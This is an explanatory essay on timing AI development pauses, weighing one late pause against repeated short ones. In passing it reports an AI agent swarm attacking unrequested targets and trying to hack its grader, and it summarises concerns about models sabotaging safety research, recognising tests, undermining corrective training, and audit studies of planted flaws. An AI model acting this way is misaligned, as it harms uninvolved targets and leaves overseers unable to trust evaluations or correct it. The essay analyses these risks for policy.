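# When and How Often to Pause Frontier AI Development

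## What can be paused, and the choice between one pause and several

A pause in frontier AI development is a halt to a specific activity, such as training very large models, that lasts for a set time or until developers meet a stated condition. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are among the companies that build them. Most people who propose a pause want to give alignment research time to catch up. Ortutay describes alignment in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) as the process of making AI systems behave in line with human values and intentions.

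Proposals to pause frontier AI development reached a wide public in 2023, and by late 2026 they had begun to affect company schedules. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company was delaying the training of its next Claude model by at least six weeks. Supporters of pausing still disagree about when to pause and whether to do so once or many times. Understanding that disagreement requires knowing how developers make a frontier model, because "pausing AI" can mean halting any of several activities, and halting one usually leaves the others running.

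### How developers make and use a frontier model

General-purpose AI is built with deep learning, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts helped to prepare. A deep learning model is a large network of simple processing units, and each connection between units has a strength, called a weight. Developers train the model by running examples through the network and adjusting the weights when its output is wrong. They do not program the resulting abilities by hand, and they cannot always predict them.

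Pretraining is the first stage, in which the developer runs the network over an enormous amount of text, images or other data until it picks up general patterns. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, much of it for specialised chips. A halt to pretraining prevents the developer from starting a new generation of models, but the developer can still improve existing models, test new algorithms on a small scale and buy more chips. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, therefore expected little from Anthropic's six-week delay. The forecasting model that he and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project use gives a median estimate that it would delay dangerous capabilities by two to three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

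Developers use post-training to refine how a pretrained model performs particular tasks, reasons step by step, and treats its users. Bengio and colleagues found that since January 2025, capability gains have come increasingly from post-training and from letting a finished model use more computing power on each answer. A rule that covers only large pretraining runs therefore misses much of what makes models more capable. But a rule against all post-training would also stop a lot of practical alignment work, since developers use many of the same techniques to make models safer.

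Companies also use their models in-house, and much of that use is now AI research. Quartz (2026) reported in June that Claude accounted for more than 80% of code contributions at Anthropic, and that in a March survey of 130 employees the median respondent estimated a roughly fourfold gain in output. Researchers use the term recursive self-improvement for AI systems helping to build more capable successors, which then do the same. Amodei, quoted by Lifland, describes it as a spectrum that runs from models writing data-filtering code to a future model building its successor with no human intervention or understanding. A system that could automate AI research this way is a common example of transformative AI, meaning AI that could change the world as much as the industrial revolution did.

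A waiting period bars a company from using a new model to help improve later ones until a fixed time after training has passed. It restricts only this internal use, so training and sales can continue. Gangwar reported in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (2026) that Anthropic is introducing a 14-day waiting period. Lifland projects that such a rule, if the company kept to it throughout, would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks. His figures come from a single forecasting model, so his ranking of the two measures deserves more weight than the exact numbers.

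Delaying a model's release to customers protects the public from the model's mistakes and from people who would misuse it. But it does little against recursive self-improvement, because the company can still use the model to build the next one.

Some proposals would also pause algorithmic research and chip manufacturing, which support every stage of AI development. In *We're Not Ready*, Karnofsky (2023), then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote that if everyone shared his views, he would want a global pause on three kinds of work: general enhancement of AI capabilities, building the hardware most useful for large training runs, and algorithmic innovation that feeds into capability. He was much less sure about "partial pauses" that stop large runs but let the rest advance, partly because capabilities might jump suddenly when the pause ended (the problem of compute overhang). A single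 company must also choose how much to pause. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, allows for a developer that stops only its frontier training runs and for one that also stops small-scale capabilities research. The wider pause is harder to police. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, notes that algorithmic research is more difficult to monitor, verify or prevent than access to computing power.

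### Pauses, pacing, bans and late products

Pacing means slowing capability gains without halting development. Amodei proposed it in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) to give companies adequate time to align and safeguard their models, and to let outside evaluators confirm that they have done so. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and announced the delay to Claude's pretraining. The two statements are consistent only if "pausing" means halting all development. Under the narrower definition, Anthropic's delay is a pause, because the company halted a named activity for a minimum time for safety reasons.

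It is harder to say how much the company gave up. According to Ortutay, no particular incident prompted the decision, and Amodei wanted to improve security and alignment before training began. In response to StanislavKrym's (2026) post on the forum LessWrong, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, one reader asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining some models and would have spent the time on post-training anyway. Another replied that such a public false claim would invite a whistleblower. Neither had evidence about the company's original schedule.

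A pause has an end, either a date or a condition, so a permanent ban is not a pause. A product launch that a company delays because of bugs, costs or marketing is not a pause in any useful sense either.

If a pause is meant to end when a condition is met, resuming development requires a separate decision. Carlsmith calls simply halting further progress "red-lighting" and approving further steps once they are safe enough "green-lighting". He expects international green-lighting to be difficult because countries may not be able to run joint safety evaluations without sharing algorithms and other secrets.

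Evaluations test what a model can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards work. Whoever approves the next step will rely on them, but they have known weaknesses. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap," meaning that performance before release does not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world. They add that models now more often tell tests from real use. Amodei's remedies include embedded evaluators, outside assessors with employee-like access to an AI company who can examine the training process as well as the finished model.

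### The 2023 open letter

Anyone who proposes a pause has to specify when it starts, how long it lasts and how many times it happens. The pause can start on a set date or in response to a trigger, which is an observable condition such as a particular test result.

The best-known proposal is *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter published on 22 March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology. The letter, which eventually gathered 31,810 signatures, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. It proposed a single pause, starting immediately and lasting at least six months, during which labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors. If the labs could not arrange it quickly,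 governments were to impose a moratorium.

Nine days later, the Future of Life Institute set out the limits of its request in *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). It did not seek to stop all AI research or the use of products already on the market. It suggested using the total computation in a training run to judge whether a system was "more powerful than GPT-4". That was a reasonable proxy when most gains came from larger training runs, but it is a weaker one now. The institute also conceded that the governance work it had in mind would take longer than the six-month pause it requested.

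No leading developer adopted the six-month halt, but the letter prompted political activity. Within days, a policy group asked the US Federal Trade Commission to stop new GPT releases, and UNESCO called on governments to adopt an ethical framework for AI. In September 2025 the Future of Life Institute went further and sought a prohibition on superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. The proposal set conditions for lifting the prohibition but no date, which puts it close to a ban.

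In June 2026, Quartz reported, Anthropic argued that a pause by one lab would only change who leads the field, and that a credible slowdown would need several well-resourced labs in several countries to stop under the same verifiable conditions. By September, according to White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*, major developers were backing Amodei's call to slow down. They endorsed a slower pace, not the halt that the 2023 signatories had wanted.

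### Scott Alexander's five categories

In the autumn of 2023, the writer Scott Alexander reviewed an online debate about pausing AI in *Pause For Thought*, a post on Astral Codex Ten. The participants all thought AI was dangerous but disagreed about what "pause" meant, and Alexander sorted their positions into five groups.

- **Simple pause.** Companies stop for six months or some other fixed time, as in the open letter. The organisers found nobody to defend it, although many of the participants had signed. Alexander's explanation was that the letter was a compromise between positions. Most people also expected the labs to need more than six months of preparation before their next big training run, in which case the pause would change nothing.
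- **Surgical pause.** Developers stop just before dangerous AI, when alignment researchers have the most advanced models to study, and stay stopped for as long as their lead over less careful rivals allows.
- **Regulatory pause.** Development stops until governments have set up an agency to examine new frontier models. David Manheim, one of the debaters, had in mind something like the US Food and Drug Administration, with a fast track for small models.
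- **Total stop.** Governments halt frontier development altogether, on the view that even a regulator's tests might fail to catch a deceptive system or might themselves be dangerous. Alexander thought this could buy a few decades at most.
- **No pause.** Development continues, because a halt would do more harm than good. Nora Belrose defended this position.

The scheme is useful as history, but its categories classify pauses by different features. "Surgical" refers to when a pause happens and how long it lasts, "regulatory" to what must happen before work resumes, and "total" to how much work stops. None of the categories is a series of short pauses, though the regulatory pause comes closest, since an agency that examined every new frontier model would in effect impose a wait at each step. Karnofsky explicitly described a series in the same year. Developers would scale up a little when they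 could show negligible catastrophic risk, then stop again, and the whole process would perhaps last decades.

Here is how some of these proposals, and Anthropic's two measures of 2026, answer the questions of timing, length and number.

| Proposal | What halts | Start | Length | How many times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, open letter | Training of systems beyond GPT-4 | At once (March 2023) | At least six months | Once |
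| Surgical pause, in Astral Codex Ten | Frontier development | Just before dangerous AI | As long as the lead allows | Once |
| Karnofsky, ideal case | Capability work, key hardware, related algorithms | At once (2023), then before each risky step | Until the next step carries negligible catastrophic risk | As many as necessary |
| Anthropic, pretraining delay | Pretraining of the next model | November 2026 | At least six weeks | Once so far |
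| Anthropic, waiting period | Use of a new model to improve later ones | After training a new model | 14 days | Once per model, if the experiment continues |

### The question

The choice between one pause and several matters most when time to pause is scarce. A pause budget is the total pause time that politics, competition and money will allow, if there is a limit. The budget may depend partly on lead time, which is how many months a developer or country is ahead of its nearest rival. In a passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei writes that the gap between leading US companies seldom exceeds a few months, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to twelve.

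Some people question whether the budget has to be that size. *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) regroups the options into a "Plan A", a global pause that would ideally last decades, and a "Plan C", in which the leading careful companies use their joint lead to work on alignment at the last moment because nobody has managed to stop the race. Lifland thinks that only many years of slowdown could make the risk very small, and he wants an immediate pause in AI research and development, partly to show China that the United States is serious about a deal. If diplomacy could secure decades, how to divide up a few months would matter much less, although Karnofsky's sequence shows that even a long slowdown can happen in stages.

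If developers can pause for only a limited total time, would alignment work gain more from a single pause just before the first system that could be transformative, or from short pauses after each major capability step, with an evaluation during each? With six months, for instance, developers could pause once for six months or six times for one month each. They could also take a few short pauses and keep the remaining time in reserve.

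Anyone who favours a single late pause has to assume that a month of alignment research is worth considerably more with the last model before transformative AI than with earlier ones. They must also assume that someone will recognise that model in time, that the developers who have it will still have a lead and be willing to use it to pause, that no irreversible harm will have happened before then, and that the necessary work can be done in one stretch.

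The case for repeated short pauses depends on other assumptions. A few weeks must be long enough to learn something about a new model, and enough of what evaluators learn must apply to its successors. The pauses must slow the development that matters, not just move it to a stage that nobody has paused. Developers must observe every pause, even when a rival does not, and the total delay must not use up the lead before the decisive step.

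## The argument for a single late pause

The case for a single late pause rests on five premises:

1. A month of alignment research achieves more when researchers have more capable models to study and to help with the work.
2. Pause time is scarce, so each month that developers spend early leaves them one month fewer later.
3. Someone can recognise the last model before transformative AI while it is still the latest model.
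4. Developers or governments can start a pause at that moment.
5. The harm that AI might do before then is tolerable.

If all five hold, developers should save their pause budget for that moment. If any one fails, a different policy looks better. If a month of research were equally useful with any model, developers could pause whenever it was politically easiest. If pause time were unlimited, they could pause today and again later. If nobody can recognise the last model before transformative AI, developers may well stop a generation too early or too late. If nobody can make them stop, the months they saved are useless. Finally, a disaster before the pause could do more harm than the better-timed research would do good.

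Premise 1 also has to hold in a strong form to justify putting all the time into one late pause. The last month of that pause must be worth more than the first month of any earlier one. Researchers will try their most promising experiments first, so each further month of a pause will tend to yield less. As an invented example, suppose the first month of a late pause is worth three times the first month of an earlier one, and each month within a pause is worth a quarter less than the month before. The fifth month of the late pause is then worth 0.95 times as much as the first month of an earlier one, and the sixth is worth 0.71 times as much. Developers with six months would do best to spend four months on the late pause and one after each of two earlier models.

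### Reasons to wait, in 2023 and 2026

The journalist Kelsey Piper responded to the open letter within days in *Is it time for a pause?* (2023). She thought it was most important to pause when the next model "would be powerful enough to obsolete humans entirely". Ideally, developers would also have paused after GPT-4, tested it, built something slightly bigger, paused again, and kept repeating this cycle. She did not expect developers to cooperate that much in practice, so she valued an early pause mainly as preparation for the late one.

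Piper had several doubts about the letter's six-month pause. She thought a short pause would achieve little unless people used it to set binding standards and build good evaluations, and she would have preferred to require outside audits before developers trained dangerous models. The pause might also have held back only OpenAI, since perhaps no other company could train anything beyond GPT-4 within six months. Its rivals could have used the time to catch up, and OpenAI might then have attempted an even larger training run to regain its lead.

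The researcher Carl Shulman did not sign the letter either. He expected a pause to have much more effect later, and he worried that a voluntary one in 2023 would use up whatever willingness there was to pause. He might have judged a binding agreement among the great powers differently.

Other participants in the 2023 debate wanted a conditional pause, in which developers continue until a standard evaluation finds a dangerous ability, then stop until they can show that they can control the risk. They pointed out that this would give researchers stronger models to work with. They also expected clearer evidence of danger to increase the political will to pause and lengthen the pause, and they expected companies to accept it more easily because none would have to give up something it was already doing. Only the point about stronger models supports premise 1. The others are about how much pause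 time there will be and how easily a pause can start.

In his September 2026 essay, Amodei made the strongest version of the claim about models. He wrote that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because nobody had a good answer for how they would use the extra time. The models of that year could not act coherently as agents or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks. He compared studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and believes that even an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical capability could greatly reduce the risk.

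The comparison with bacteria goes too far. When GPT-4 was new, Piper called the period a golden age for alignment work because researchers finally had models on which they could usefully test ways to change behaviour, measure capabilities and notice deception. Amodei's company was training its own models throughout 2023, so he is hardly neutral on whether it should have stopped. But his point about agents is stronger, since researchers could not observe a model misusing an ability it did not yet have.

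His argument also supports a *late* pause less than it first appears to. It compares 2023 with 2026 and does not show that researchers will learn more per month from the models of 2028 than from those of 2026. If current models are an almost endless source of insight, researchers already have enough to study and mostly lack time. That is a reason to slow down now, as Amodei proposed.

### Capable models as objects of study

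More capable models could make alignment research more productive because researchers can study them and use them to help do the research. The evidence for the benefit from studying them is better because it does not depend on trusting the model.

The most striking recent example is an accident that Amodei calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident. (Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and datasets.) A swarm of AI agents carried out cyberattacks on targets that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. Some agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and the swarm tried to hack into the "grader", the system that scored its performance. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei adds that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

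Investigators could not have learned about this kind of group behaviour from a 2023 chatbot. But one incident cannot show how fast researchers learn from such failures, or whether what they learn will apply to the next model.

Anthropic researchers reported a more controlled test in 2025. A "red team" planted an alignment flaw in a model, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task, and several "blue teams" tried to find it. More than one succeeded, and some made good use of interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. Because the red team knew what the flaw was, it could check the blue teams' answers, whereas investigators of an accident usually cannot check theirs. But a planted flaw may be easier to find than one that arises in training and that the model has some reason to hide.

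Neither case measures what premise 1 is about. To measure it, researchers would have to run the same alignment project on a weaker and a stronger model and compare what they learned from each about the strongest model's successor.

There is also some reason to expect the gains to shrink. Models now recognise tests more often, which makes the results less reliable. A sufficiently capable model with hidden aims could undermine the training meant to correct it. So a more capable model may show more of the behaviour that matters but be harder to study.

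### Capable models as research workers

In *AI for AI safety* (2025), Carlsmith sets out the argument for using AI labour on alignment. AI systems already score outputs during training, label parts of a network for interpretability researchers, and check other models' written reasoning for signs of cheating. He expects later systems to do much more of the research, from proposing ideas to running experiments and interpreting the results.

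Carlsmith describes a "sweet spot" in capability. Models there are strong enough to radically improve safety research, risk evaluation and society's ability to restrain AI, provided people can get them to do the work, but they have no workable way of disempowering humanity given the precautions in place. If developers can exercise only a limited amount of restraint, he argues, using it in the sweet spot gives them time for AI-driven improvements that earlier models could not have made. He doubts that restraint is limited in this way.

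Suppose an AI researcher works five times as fast as a person, gains another factor of three by never stopping, and gains a factor of four by sharing context and switching between cheap and expensive versions of itself. It would do 60 months of human work in one month. Much of that speedup disappears if people have to check the results. If a tenth of the project still has to happen at human speed, the whole project runs less than nine times as fast.

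The available figures, such as Anthropic's data on how much of its code Claude writes and on its employees' output, cover work on products and capabilities as well as safety. They make it plausible that models speed up the engineering in alignment research, but they provide little evidence about whether models can find the right problem or recognise a bad solution.

Carlsmith takes three objections most seriously:

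- **Evaluation failures.** People may be unable to judge whether an AI system's safety work is any good, and so unable to get good work out of it.
- **Differential sabotage.** A system that seeks power may do honest work on capabilities and quietly spoil the safety research.
- **Dangerous rogue options.** A system capable enough to help may also be capable enough to take over, in which case people need to have aligned it before they can safely use it.

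None of these shows that AI help is useless. People can check some safety work, such as finding and patching a software vulnerability, far more easily than a theory of how a model forms its goals. Better security and monitoring can also widen the sweet spot. But alignment may depend most on work that is harder to hand over to AI.

The more general objection is that models will speed up capabilities research at least as much as safety research. This is a serious problem while both continue. During a pause, developers could direct nearly all their AI labour at safety, but only if the pause also bans using models for capabilities research.

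A late pause is also hard to time, because a model that can do most alignment research can probably do much of AI research in general, which would make it transformative. The last model before that point may therefore be a useful assistant to a research team but not a substitute for one. Carlsmith worries that AI could become able to automate capabilities research well before it has the abilities that safety work needs, which would make the timing harder. He also allows that the sweet spot might not exist, or that developers might pass through it too quickly to benefit. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, accepts a later stop. For many settings of his model, developers should reach human-level general AI quickly and pause briefly before fully deploying it.

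Even people who expect AI to help disagree about how much time it will save. Lifland does not think researchers are within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI systems speeding up the work. He calls the companies' plans for using these systems "nebulous". If he is right, a late pause of six months will be far too short.

### Work that mostly needs time

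Much of the work needed before transformative AI depends less on the latest model. Governments need years to negotiate treaties and to hire people who understand what they are regulating. Companies need time to secure their data centres against theft. Some theoretical work may need little more than a few good researchers and a long time to think. A six-month pause just before the decisive step would be a poor time to start any of this work.

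Most of this work can go on while development continues, so it does not by itself justify an early pause. The treaty negotiator needs to start early, but companies can keep training models in the meantime. An early pause helps only where continued development interferes with the work, for example because safety staff are busy with the next launch or each new model makes the draft standards obsolete. AI systems may also speed up some of these tasks. Carlsmith suggests they could verify code and help design ways to monitor an international agreement.

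Some people reject premise 1 more completely. They think AI labour will be either unhelpful or unsafe until humans have made radical progress on alignment. Carlsmith attributes a version of this view to the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for its early theoretical work on AI risk. These leaders wanted to enhance human intelligence first and leave alignment to the smarter humans. That would require a long global pause, and people who hold this view have little reason to wait for better models before starting it.

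### Would research stagnate?

Nora Belrose (2023) opposed pausing altogether in *AI pause will likely backfire*, partly because she thought it would damage alignment research. She reasoned that engineers rarely get a complex system right the first time, so they build it, see what goes wrong and fix it. A pause at GPT-4 would force researchers to keep testing their ideas on models that, in her view, developers could already align pretty well.

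Her evidence comes from the years before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020. Alignment researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to experiment on, so they mostly wrote theory, argued about philosophy and ran occasional toy experiments. By her account, this work did very little to help align powerful AI, and some of it spread misleading ideas. Progress came later, with methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to train it. She expected a pause to bring another "winter", in which plausible but false theories would become orthodoxy because nobody could test them.

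The period before 2020 is a weak comparison for a pause, because researchers in a 2023 pause would have kept GPT-4 and, by Piper's account, had many open questions to study on it. MIRI's theoretical programme may have failed because the problem is hard, so its failure does not show that the newer empirical methods will succeed. Critics of reinforcement learning from human feedback suspect that it teaches a model to play a nicer character without changing its goals.

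Belrose's argument also counts against a long late pause. If developers freeze the frontier just before transformative AI, researchers can test their ideas only on the last permitted model, not on the successor they are worried about. They will eventually run short of informative experiments. Six months is probably too short for this to happen, but over a decade the worry is much more serious. Her reasoning favors many small steps in capability, with each well-tested generation of models helping researchers align the next.

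### Six months in 2023, or six months at the end

In two hypothetical worlds, AI developers can pause for exactly six months. Those in one world pause in 2023, after GPT-4, while those in the other wait until just before transformative AI. For simplicity, every developer in both worlds observes the pause, and nobody makes up the lost time afterwards.

| | Pause in 2023 | Pause just before transformative AI |
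|---|---|---|
| Best models available | Chatbots at the level of GPT-4 | Agents that do much of a company's AI research |
| Failures to study | Users tricking a model into harmful answers, hostile replies | Unrequested attacks by groups of agents, attempts to hack a grader |
| AI help with research | Mostly routine tasks | Potentially most experiments, if people can trust the results |
| Chances to test findings on later models | Several generations | Few or none before the decisive step |

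In both worlds, transformative AI arrives six months late and alignment researchers get six extra months. The only difference is which models the researchers have during that time.

Old models usually remain available to the companies that built them. A researcher who wants another six months with GPT-4 can have them in 2024 or 2026, but the time to study the last model before transformative AI ends when its successor arrives. The 2023 pause therefore gives extra time to the research that needed it least. This seems to me the best argument for premise 1, and it holds even if GPT-4 was an excellent model to study.

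The one real advantage of the 2023 pause is that its results can accumulate. A better evaluation method invented in 2023 would have helped every team that studied a later model, and those teams would have found the method's faults. Researchers who invent a method in the final six months have to rely on it almost immediately. So the early pause is better for developing basic methods that take several generations of models to mature, while the late pause is better for investigating dangerous abilities that only the newest models have.

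Premise 1 is well supported if we compare GPT-4 with the agents of 2026. It is much less certain that the last model before transformative AI will be enough more useful than those agents to justify saving every month of pause for it.

### Harm before the pause

A single late pause leaves people exposed to whatever less advanced AI can do before the pause. After the Hugging Face incident, Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He put the possible damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The world could recover from that, but an engineered pandemic might be far worse. Carlsmith notes, as one argument for pausing earlier, that the background risk of a biological catastrophe could rise as AI gives more people the relevant abilities, perhaps faster than defences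 improve.

An earlier pause reduces such harm only if people use it to fix the weakness or to build defences that are ready when the dangerous ability appears. If developers had stopped for six months in 2023 and then continued as before, the swarm would probably have attacked Hugging Face six months later than it did.

The timing also affects how dangerous the pause is. During a late pause, powerful models already exist, and people may continue to use them. Carlsmith warns that precautions may be all that keeps models in his sweet spot from having a way to disempower humanity, and that these models could quickly improve frontier AI if someone used them for that. Stolen model weights or a single careless company would matter far more during such a pause than in 2023.

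Opinions about what is tolerable can change quickly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, wrote that until the Hugging Face hack he would have called it premature to force AI companies to slow down. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the situation to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon, where the only sensible thing is to stop the car. Braking late may be reasonable if the driver can see the edge, but in fog every further kilometre is a risk. On this analogy, the risk of harm before a late pause depends on how well we can recognise the right moment to stop.

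Premise 5 is therefore plausible for failures that people can notice and repair, such as the Hugging Face attack, but it is hard to defend for a pandemic or a permanent loss of control. If evaluators find that a model makes either substantially more likely, developers should pause and address that risk, even if they believe transformative AI is still years away.

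## Whether an early pause uses up the chance of a later one

The argument for a single late pause requires that pausing early reduces the pause budget, and that any budget not used early remains available later. The first condition can hold without the second. For example, if holiday leave expires in December, each day taken reduces the days left, but unused days can't be taken in January.

Four things could limit how long developers can pause in total: their lead over rivals, their money, political will and public patience. Lead time is the closest of these to a fixed amount and political will the furthest from it, although developers can lose their lead without using it to pause.

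### What sets the limit

A developer that stops all capability work for a month while its rivals carry on loses about a month of lead. In a 2024 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Carl Shulman pointed out that if only the companies most worried about extinction pause, the least worried companies gain influence. A pause that covers only training would also leave countries outside it free to build chip factories and data centres, so those who paused might never regain their lead. A developer loses less of its lead in a narrower pause. Anthropic probably gives up little by going six weeks without pretraining, for the same reason that Lifland expects those weeks to gain little time.

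But a lead is hard to save for later. A rival can close the gap with a better idea, a bigger data centre or stolen model weights, even if the leader never pauses. A company that is six months ahead in 2026 cannot count on being six months ahead in 2028. If every serious rival pauses at once, nobody loses any of their lead.

Money is easier to replace. A company that pauses permanently loses some money because sales are delayed and some staff and chips have less to do. But it keeps earning from the models it already sells, so it may be able to afford another pause a year later if its customers have not left for a competitor.

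Political will is the readiness of officials and executives to start a pause and keep it going. In the United States it has risen and fallen with events. Leicht, in *The Flood*, calls American AI policy erratic, sometimes draconian and then hands-off once politicians stop caring or companies decide to use their best models only internally. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* describes an equally quick change among researchers, who sounded optimistic until the Hugging Face attack became public and a pause or slowdown began to look likely. These are commentators' impressions, not measurements. But if they are right, an accident created the will to pause that appeared in the summer of 2026. It had not been saved up, and a few quiet months could end it. A government that declines to pause while it is willing may therefore not preserve its chance to pause later.

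Public patience is how long people will put up with the drawbacks of a pause. It depends on what those drawbacks are and on what people think they got in return, so the first pause could lengthen or shorten it.

### The Better Futures exchange

Two writers argued over the pause budget in April 2026 in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* on the Effective Altruism Forum. The thread was about a series of essays from the research organisation Forethought on how to improve the futures in which humanity survives. Tom Davidson, a Forethought researcher, defended a later pause. His opponent appears to be Wei Dai, who has long warned that AI companies are neglecting the philosophical problems in alignment.

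Dai argued for pausing at once, so that people would have time to work out how to make the first human-level AIs competent and critical moral advisers rather than systems that flatter their users. Davidson replied that a pause would do much more for such problems, "plausibly by 10x", once AI was capable enough to help solve them. He would choose an international pause in two years over one now.

Dai asked, "Why assume that there can only be one pause?" He argued that an early pause could build the precedent and infrastructure for the next one, and improve the AI systems that researchers would rely on during it. He conceded that if there was only enough willpower for a single short pause, the best time for it was unclear.

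Davidson said he had normally thought of pauses as "limited chips", so that using one early leaves fewer for later. He considered that reasonable for anyone worried about irresponsible developers catching up, or for people now alive who hope that AI will help them survive. (A month of delay harms the second group about the same amount whenever it comes, so the total delay they can accept is close to fixed.) He accepted that a pause today might make a later one more likely, but said it might also make a later one less likely if people saw nothing concretely useful come out of it. He thought that pausing shortly after GPT-4 would have achieved almost nothing useful.

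Davidson's factor of ten is a guess, and he called his views on the subject very tentative. It also applies only to the problems Dai had listed, not to all alignment research. Even so, it makes Dai's question more important. Suppose a one-month pause now is worth 1 unit and a six-month pause later is worth 10 units a month, or 60 in all. If the early month shortens the later pause by a month, developers give up 10 units to gain 1. If it only changes the chance that the later pause happens, lowering that chance by two percentage points loses 1.2 units, more than the early month was worth, and raising it by two points more than doubles the benefit. On these invented numbers, the early pause's effect on the later one matters far more than what researchers achieve during it, and nobody can estimate that effect to within two points.

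Dai also doubted that waiting would bring the right kind of help from AI, because AI training needs either huge amounts of data or quick, easily obtained feedback, and philosophy and long-term strategy offer neither. By the time of a late pause, AI might speed up coding and the manipulation of people far more than philosophy. It might even slow philosophy down by producing plausible but bad arguments faster than anyone can refute them. Davidson expected AI to help philosophy more than science, because philosophers don't have to wait for experiments. He added that AI systems had been pretty good at philosophy and strategy so far.

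Dai wanted the first pause to end only when developers could build AIs that were aligned and competent at philosophy and strategy. Davidson asked whether developers could do that at all with the AI of 2026. If it would take years, Dai was proposing a long first pause, possibly followed by others, and his argument is less relevant to whether a pause of a few weeks would help the next one.

### Grace's four answers

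The researcher Katja Grace argued for pausing as soon as possible in a short 2026 post. She listed four reasons people give for waiting: the latest models will help with safety research, pausing credit is limited and an early pause could use it up, the public may turn against a pause that seems to have been unnecessary, and today's models are not dangerous. She claimed only that her answers to these reasons were at least as likely to be true as the reasons themselves. Dickens (2026) endorsed her case in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP* and added that a later pause would be harder to bring about.

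Grace replied to those who want the most advanced models for safety research that nobody can stop at the exact moment they choose. Stopping takes time, and AI keeps getting more dangerous in the meantime. Anyone aiming for the last moment therefore has to start early, even if better models would help safety research. How early depends on who is stopping. One reader thought the US government could achieve most of a pause by ordering the big American companies to stop and settling the details afterwards, and cited the controls it had recently placed on Anthropic's Fable model. Another objected that halting public deployment does little good while development continues. An international pause would take longer, since governments would have to negotiate it and might then agree to begin two years later. Grace's argument is therefore stronger for a treaty than for a domestic order.

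She replied to the argument about limited credit that a pause now would greatly increase the chance of another. In her view, many people withhold support because they think a pause is impossible, and one successful pause would show them it can be done. It would also leave procedures and institutions that a later pause could use, and give officials experience before a pause matters most.

The best evidence on this question comes from research on political capital. In *AI coordination needs clear wins*, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger (2022) cited studies of American presidents that found success in Congress led to more success, higher approval and long-term gains for the president's party. A simple model would predict instead that each law passed uses up some of the president's influence. Hubinger concluded that people who want AI companies to cooperate should begin with small, clear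 wins and work up to larger ones. He also warned that a failed attempt has the opposite effect.

The comparison is imperfect because presidents who win early may have had more allies to begin with, in which case their victories did not create their influence. A president's win is also easy to recognise because the bill passes, but developers can complete a pause as planned and people may still disagree about whether it achieved anything. Anthropic's delay is small enough to fit Hubinger's advice, but it will help the next pause only if the company can show what it did with the time.

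Asking for a pause can also use up political will that other measures need. In the 2024 interview, Rob Wiblin suggested that for any given level of public support, people worried about AI should seek the policies that add the most safety and annoy their opponents least. The proposed six-month halt annoyed opponents a great deal for an uncertain gain. Shulman agreed, and preferred alignment research and rules that let governments supervise the companies. He was enthusiastic about a US executive order that required developers to report on the training of powerful new models, because it gave up little progress and kept a later pause possible. Officials can therefore build some of Grace's machinery, such as definitions and reporting, while training continues, but they will not find out whether companies obey an order to stop until they give one.

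Another reader of Grace's post doubted that anyone believes in a fixed budget for the kind of pause she seemed to want. The reader argued that people who say "we can only pause for a few months" usually mean one country or company pausing while others are a few months behind. The reader is right about most of the fixed-budget argument, because the limit comes mainly from the pausing party's lead over its rivals, and an international pause with few holdouts largely removes it.

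The claim that models are not dangerous yet has become less plausible. Grace answered that some models seemed somewhat dangerous, that nobody could tell how dangerous the new ones were, and that waiting for certainty meant starting very late. The Hugging Face attack supports her first point.

### When a pause finds nothing

Grace also answered that people substantially hate AI but feel powerless because they believe technological progress cannot be stopped. If they saw institutions change its course, she wrote, they would become more active, not less.

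Polls support part of this. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reported that 64% of the 2,140 US adults it surveyed in late September 2026 thought AI was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. Only 8% thought it was developing too slowly. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that about eight in ten called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China. But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported earlier that month that Americans wanted to slow AI development, not stop it.

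Both polls came after the Hugging Face attack, and a single reading cannot show whether the attack changed anyone's mind. The polls are good evidence that many Americans would tolerate a slower pace. But they came two months before Anthropic's delay, so they cannot show whether seeing a first pause would use up that tolerance.

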